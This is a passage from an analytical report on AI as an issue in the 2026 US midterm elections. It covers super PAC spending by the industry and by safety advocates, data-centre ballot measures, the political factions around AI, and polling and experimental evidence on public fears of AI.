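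Gage counts $29.5 million spent for or against Bores because of AI. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. Jobs and Democracy spent $15 million for him, and three other groups, including Dream NYC and the Guardrails Alliance, brought the total on his side to $21.3 million. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher in a field of eight, with 35 percent of the vote to Lasher's 39 percent.

Bores's supporters had outspent the industry by 2.6 to 1, so Gage takes the result as a sign of the limits of AI money in general. But Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher once worked, also put about $10 million into a super PAC supporting Lasher, and gave no reason connected with AI. Counting that money with the industry's brings the spending on Lasher's side to about $18 million, against $21.3 million for Bores. Nobody can tell from a four-point margin which of these sums mattered, or whether voters simply preferred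 Lasher.

The industry also gained little in policy. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies involved, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026). Leading the Future could still hope that other legislators would notice that the legislator who wrote a state AI law had lost. But the spending also made AI "a more visible issue for voters", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), published the next day.

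Two of the network's donors decided against giving more. Brockman had planned to give another $25 million but withdrew after many OpenAI employees objected. In October the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports both decisions. The same month Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

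Both networks then became much more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but shortly before the November election Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Donors who avoid close races also avoid public defeats, so this retreat is better evidence that the industry feared voters than any statement it made.

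### Reading the November results

According to the news publication Transformer's tracker of federal filings, the industry's side had spent $27.9 million and groups wanting stricter rules had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, three days after the election, though other counts differ.

| | Industry side | Side favouring stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| All tracked groups, federal filings to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
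| Bores primary | $8.2 million | $21.3 million |
| Main network's total, as Bloomberg reported it | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Main network's candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Some of the difference comes from what each total covers. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker covers only federal elections, so it would miss the $2 million or more that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Public First's total comes from the group itself and may include work the tracker doesn't count as campaign spending. The side favouring stricter rules outspent the industry by 1.6 to 1 according to the filings, but by only about 1.2 to 1 according to the networks' totals.

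ynet took the filings as proof that the safety camp had beaten the accelerationists financially. But nearly half of the $44.4 million went to one losing primary. Without that race, the sides spent $23.1 million and $19.7 million. These are also small sums by the standards of the year. Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, and Fairshake spent $166 million.

Win counts are an even poorer measure of influence. Leading the Future's 41 winners include many in safe seats. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* had reported the same pattern in the Texas primaries, where the network spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on another candidate, although neither race was close. Gage finds that all three candidates the network backed in competitive general election races lost. The most spending went to support Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina,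 on whom two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million.

Winning candidates do not always adopt their sponsors' views either. Donalds endorsed state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after he won. Voters may not have known that an AI group was helping these candidates. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* and found one that praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan is about AI, so votes won this way are not evidence of voters' views on AI.

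Public First helped elect people with a record on AI regulation. Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, won a House seat, and so did Wiener, two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They may find it hard to pass anything. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a network needs far fewer allies there to stop a bill than to pass one.

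Local votes on data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on, went heavily against the industry. Voters in ten states decided 41 measures, and 40 of the decisions restricted data centres. The average margin was 49 points, according to a headline in Fortune. Some measures banned or suspended construction, while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio. Measures also reach the ballot mainly where people already object to a data centre, so the 41 places are not a representative sample of the country.

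### Did AI decide any races?

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) quotes Shaunna Thomas, founder of the Guardrails Alliance, as saying that standing with the technology industry had been an "absolute catastrophe" for Republicans.

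Other polls suggest AI mattered little to voters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most AI regulation, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, they ranked tenth of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change. A conservative columnist for Blaze Media (2026) writes that in the exit polls almost 40 percent of voters named the economy as their top issue and nearly a third named the state of democracy.

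The results are compatible for the same reason as in the expert surveys, which is that people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. Most voters can therefore care about AI while very few would change their vote because of it. For example, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that most Republicans did not want a data centre in their area either, and they still voted mainly for Republicans.

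Researchers writing in Talking Points Memo report that, in an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 48 percent of those who opposed local data centres intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and supporting Democrats remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. Some people may have turned to the Democrats because of data centres, while others who already leaned Democratic may have picked up the opposition from the party's advertisements. ynet, again following Politico, reports that no Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, and that 659 did in the 2026 cycle.

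The size of the Democratic victory makes it even harder to isolate AI's effect on the results. By early December Democrats had won 260 House seats and Republicans had lost nine seats in the Senate, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke*. Two populist super PACs, the Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, claim a perfect record because all eleven of their general election targets lost. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven targets were ten people, and nine of them were Republicans running in a bad year for their party. The defeat of the tenth, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, is more informative because the Democratic victory can't explain it, but it is only one case.

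Data centers may not have decided the race in South Carolina, which looks like the strongest example. Trump had won the state by 18 points, and the Democrat Annie Andrews beat Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". But Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection of children online. Mississippi elected its first Democratic senator in 44 years at the same election, so a Republican could lose in a strongly Republican state without that nickname.

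Public First backed supporters of AI regulation in both parties, so its record offers a rough test of whether the issue moved many votes. If it had, the Republicans the group backed might have survived where other Republicans lost. Most of them lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was among the exceptions, while four of the group's Democrats won prominent House races in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. A better test would compare the margins of the Republicans it backed with those of other Republicans in similar districts.

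The Blaze column also cites Adam Kovacevich, a Democrat who worked on Google's policy team before founding the technology group Chamber of Progress. He observed that Democrats running for governor did better if they had not supported bans on data centres. He has an interest in that conclusion, and the candidates were running in different states. Even so, his observation is another reason for doubt. Unease about AI probably lost some Republicans votes, but nobody has yet shown that it changed the winner of a particular race.

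The ballot measures avoid most of this difficulty, since voters decided on data centres separately from candidates. They are the clearest evidence of what people were willing to vote against, though not of fear of AI itself or agreement with the safety community. In the August survey, 65 percent of respondents opposed data centres in their communities, as did 52 percent of Republicans. When asked for their reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills, while 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry.

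### Six factions and a new question

The three belief packages of 2022 don't explain a coalition of Sanders, Bannon and people worried about their water supply. Gage's guide to American AI politics identifies six factions. She runs the Higher Ground Institute, a progressive organisation linked to Higher Ground Labs, which invests in campaign technology for Democrats. She describes the left-wing populists in the most detail and calls them the "accountability wing of the progressive movement", but warns that the Democratic wave may explain their victories.

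| Faction | Nearest camp in 2022 | Part in the 2026 elections |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Right | Accelerationists | Funded Leading the Future |
| AI Safety | Safety community | Funded Public First and its allies |
| AI Ethics | Ethics researchers | No campaign money |
| AI Populists | None, though ethics researchers shared their distrust of companies | Funded attacks on candidates close to the industry |
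| MAGA Populists | None | Voters against data centres; candidates whom both networks courted |
| Pragmatists | None | Worked on the text of bills |

Gage says the other factions start from an answer to "what is AI?", while the AI Populists ask "who has power?". In her account, most people are open to the technology but reject the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with its current development. The AI Populists use harms such as surveillance and job losses to recruit people to a campaign about wealth and power. Their campaign doesn't depend on a forecast of superintelligence, so the disagreement that divided safety and ethics researchers matters much less to them.

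Populists on the right ask a similar question. In Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* (2026), Bannon asks whether the "tech bros" or the American people will "run the deal". The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes conservatives who fear for workers, families and local communities, and who object to a tiny, unaccountable elite gaining vast power. They disagree with the left about remedies and are often vague about jobs, since protecting workers from automation is awkward for a party that has long favoured business. National Public Radio's guide to the factions, in WVIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), also treats the populist right as a separate group, so the distinction doesn't depend on Gage's politics.

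Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argued in March that the contest between populists and defenders of institutions is a better guide to American politics than a humanist debate about AI's effect on dignity. Trump's order against state AI laws broke that pattern, because a populist president was serving economic elites. His populist supporters had little power to stop him. Humans First claims to represent the MAGA base on AI, but a source quoted in Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) said nobody in the group had any access to the White House. Axios also reports that Greg Casar, who leads House progressives, was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance.

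People unite more easily over who controls AI than over whether it will kill them. Safety researchers had come to the question of control through their work on coups, and ethics researchers had asked it for years. In the Bores primary, the Guardrails Alliance, which Gage counts among the AI Populists, spent $395,000 on the same side as Public First. Safety advocates and populists acted together there, but their aims conflict because Guardrails wants to make AI money "politically toxic", and much of the safety side's money comes from people who work in AI.

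The factions also use the same words for different things. In Gage's glossary, "accountability" means model evaluations to the safety faction, but antitrust cases and subpoenas to the AI Populists. "Safety" can mean preventing extinction, preventing discrimination or protecting children online, while the Tech Right sees it as a cover for regulatory capture. Candidates can promise "accountability" or "safety" to audiences who understand the words differently, but whoever writes a bill has to specify what they mean.

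The factions' usual constituencies are also split. Teachers' and professors' unions fund the Guardrails Alliance, while building unions want the jobs that data centres bring. Some AI Populists think opposition to data centres should not be tied to AI regulation. The issue divided both parties internally in 2024, but it may now become partisan. The Cato Institute notes that in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to favour the Democrat. If Republicans conclude that restricting AI is a Democratic cause, Public First will find it harder to recruit them, even though many Republican voters dislike data centres.

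### An American pattern

Much of this depends on American institutions. The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC* opened the way to unlimited election spending by companies and rich individuals. States can pass their own AI laws, so the industry has a reason to seek federal preemption and to make an example of someone like Bores. Many towns also let residents vote directly on building projects.

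ynet observes that the European Union adopted its AI Act from the top down, without campaign battles worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies lobbied hard over the Act, but mostly dealt with officials, governments and members of the European Parliament already in office. European researchers and companies may disagree about AI as sharply as American ones do, but they have had no comparable election in which to spend money on the issue.

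## Opinion polls and experiments on the public

Pollsters can ask voters separately about their fears of extinction, unemployment and nearby data centres, which ballots don't distinguish. Experimenters can vary what people read and measure which of their answers change. Polls and experiments can therefore test two claims about the public. Ethics researchers have long said that warnings of extinction crowd out concern for present harm, and the 2026 campaign led some observers to think that American opinion on AI was dividing along party lines.

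### Testing whether extinction headlines distract

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They wrote down 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not find a pattern in the data and then claim to have predicted it.

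In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as an existential threat, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

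The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The P values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses, which makes the test stricter. Without the adjustment, three or four of 69 hypotheses would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance.

| Rating | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | +0.25 (0.01) |
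| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised fear of existential harm by about a quarter of a point, and most of the changes in concern about immediate harm were also upward. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the May study. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and an ethics researcher could fairly cite it as a sign that existential fears distract from immediate harms. The fall did not recur in June, and the June figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's. But June was not an exact repeat, because half of the May participants were British and the May participants each rated one randomly chosen statement per category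 instead of all of them.

The capability ratings also have a flaw, which Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first study. The question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which combines what AI will do with what it could do. They therefore added separate questions on likelihood and impact. In every group of the June study, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and about as serious if they happened.

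The June study was partly a replication, though by the same two researchers. One response from the safety side, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, accepts the result but objects that Hoes announced it online with a reference to "sci-fi doom". If she does look down on fears of extinction, as the post suggests, her finding is more credible, because it contradicts the common criticism that those fears distract from present problems. In a University of Zurich press release, she claimed only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

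Extinction warnings could be a poor way to get people to act, even if they leave other concerns intact. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public pressure, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, and the paper is meant to help campaigners, so it is advocacy research.

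### What a few headlines cannot test

A participant can raise one rating without lowering another, but the ethics researchers' complaint was also about limited time and money. A legislator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on hiring software. The control group also read no news at all, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about discrimination to make room. And reading five headlines in one sitting is little exposure compared with three years of coverage.

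Events since 2023 provide a rough check on whether attention to extinction risk crowds out attention to present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement on extinction risk, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's AI summit a few days later looks more like crowding out, because three of its four round tables on risk covered dangers connected with extinction and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

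Funders also kept supporting ethics research, at least at first. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's DAIR Institute $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two years. An AI governance researcher who leans towards the safety side compared Google searches before and after the burst of coverage of extinction risk in spring 2023. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, while those for autonomous weapons fell.

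None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. Interest in all AI topics grew after ChatGPT, so ethics could have gained attention but less than it otherwise would have. These checks also stop in 2023, long before the much greater alarm of September 2026. A better test would be to count the hours that legislative committees spent on each subject, or to track the same foundations' grants over several years. The Pro-Human declaration omits discrimination, which suggests that a subject can drop out of a political text even if the public still cares about it.

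### The parties trade places

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the most useful trend data by party, because Pew has asked the same question since 2021. Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

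| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | +7 |

By this measure the parties are closer together than when ChatGPT appeared. The gap was 7 points in 2026, half what it was in 2022. But Democrats are now more concerned than Republicans, the reverse of 2022, and the parties are still moving in opposite directions. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. If these trends continue, the gap will soon be wider than it was in 2022.

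Trump's enthusiasm for AI is an obvious explanation for the fall in Republican concern, though that fall began in 2024, before he returned to office. Age may partly explain the rise among Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 55 percent in 2026 among adults under 30, while it fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64. Young Americans lean Democratic, so a rise in their concern would also raise concern among Democrats as a group. In a poll of voters described in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the share who were very or extremely worried about AI grew by 7 points overall between late 2023 and December 2025, but by 13 points among both liberals and voters under 30.

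The parties have diverged more clearly over whom to trust. The next table combines the job question from the same Pew series with two questions from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

| | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 70% | 58% | 68% | 75% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 70% | 54% | 61% | 74% |
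| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 60% | 59% | 53% | 65% |

Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI probably reflected who was in power more than their views on regulation. In March 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent trusted the European Union to. Among Republicans, 54 percent trusted the United States and about 33 percent trusted the European Union.

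The row on companies is better evidence of sorting, because no election changed who runs the industry. In the Harris Poll's annual ranking of company reputations, which Axios (2026) published in May, OpenAI's score differed between the parties by one point in 2024 and by 12 points in 2026, with Republicans the more favourable. Anthropic, which had defied the Pentagon, had a gap of only one point. So some people seem to judge AI companies partly by how close the companies are to the president.

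All these figures are party averages, which also change when people switch party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) avoids part of this problem by reporting on 1,241 people who answered both in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Their expectations of AI's overall effect on the country hardly changed, but their opposition to a new data centre in their own area rose by 12.5 points. In the full samples, this opposition rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, so both parties moved in the same direction on the question where opinion changed most. Four months is a short time, but this period included the start of an election campaign.

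### Agreeing about the danger, distrusting both parties

Majorities in both parties think AI is dangerous, or at least developing too fast. In a July 2026 YouGov survey, 68 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans said it was advancing too quickly. Two months later, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, found that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans roughly agreed, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten Americans, including most people in each party, thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

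The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, in which majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI destroying many jobs, hacking secure systems and leaving people unable to make their own decisions. A third of the public saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans. The parties differed most on economic inequality, which 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans called a high risk. They were divided over inequality long before AI became an issue. But in the Fox News poll ten months earlier, more than four in ten people in each party expected AI to widen the income gap, so either opinion moved quickly or the wording matters a good deal.

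Someone who fears AI still has to decide which party would handle it better, and here the polls disagree.

| Poll | Date | Trust Democrats | Trust Republicans | Trust neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | February–March 2026 | 19% | 20% | 33% |
| Fox News | April 2026 | 51% | 46% | Not reported |
| New York Times/Siena | September 2026 | 40% | 42% | Not reported |
| ABC News/Washington Post | October 2026 | 26% | 19% | 49% |

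The NBC figures come from Newsmax's *Poll* (2026), the April figures from Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, and the Times figures from the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. In the Fox poll, 97 percent of respondents picked one of the two parties. When a poll makes it easy to answer "neither", a third to a half of respondents do. If they have to choose, respondents with no real view of either party's AI policy may name the party they usually vote for.

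The one sign of a gap opening is that the parties were roughly level when ABC and the Post asked the same question in April, but Democrats led by 7 points in October. In September, though, the Times had Republicans 2 points ahead, within its margin of error, among voters rather than all adults. Age may currently matter more on this question than any national lead. In the Times poll, Republicans were 15 points ahead among voters aged 45 to 64 and 32 points behind among those under 30.

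### Does the public hold the camps' packages?

The published polls can't show whether the people who most fear extinction from AI worry least about discrimination, as the stereotypical camps of 2022 would suggest. The polls report each fear separately. In the October poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction and 65 percent a high risk to jobs. Because those figures add up to less than 100, everyone who feared extinction might also have feared for jobs, or none of them might have. Answering the question would require a table of one fear against the other, which the pollsters could produce from the answers they already have.

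The few correlations that do exist are positive. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey, asked about eight worries, including losing a job to AI, scam calls and a robot recommending cancer treatment. It combined them in one scale with an alpha of 0.87. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of questions. For *k* questions whose answers have an average correlation of *r* with each other, it is

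*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With eight questions, an alpha of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between answers, so people who worry about one use of AI tend to worry about the others. The scale covers only particular applications of AI and provides little evidence about worry over extinction.

Two other surveys bear more directly on the dispute between the camps. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), which asked people about the EU's rules, found that those who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more worried about misinformation and too little regulation. A participant in a course on AI safety surveyed 82 people and found a correlation of 0.28 between concern about safety and concern about bias. Those who answered the safety questions first were also somewhat more supportive of policies against bias. The sample is very small, and the correlation is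 weak, with one concern accounting for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other. Some people also give high ratings to whatever a survey asks about, which makes unrelated fears look connected.

Hoes and Gilardi analysed which answers went together and found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters. The two sets of ratings could still be positively correlated. A person's fear of bias may predict their fear of misinformation well and their fear of extinction less well, but still usefully. The pattern seems closer to a general unease about AI with two parts than to two competing sets of beliefs.

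*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) warns that an average correlation can also hide small groups that think quite differently. If a tenth of the public held the safety package and another tenth held the ethics package, the overall correlation would still be positive if the remaining 80 percent each worried either a lot or a little about everything.

For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), researchers collected fears about AI from 330 Americans, chosen to resemble the population, in their own words and sorted them by theme. Lost jobs, which neither the AI safety community nor AI ethics researchers had put first, came up 144 times. Uncontrollable AI, the safety community's signature worry, came up 49 times, and bias, the ethics researchers' signature worry, came up 26 times.

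Concentrated power was not among the themes, although 66 answers mentioned irresponsible use of AI, for example by countries or businesses. People readily agree that the problem exists when asked about it directly. Demand Progress, a campaign group that wanted Democrats in Congress to block preemption, commissioned a poll of 2,257 likely voters in December 2025. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 81 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. The true figures may be lower, because an advocacy group chose the statement and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. The published results also don't show whether the people who object to the companies' influence are the ones who fear extinction.
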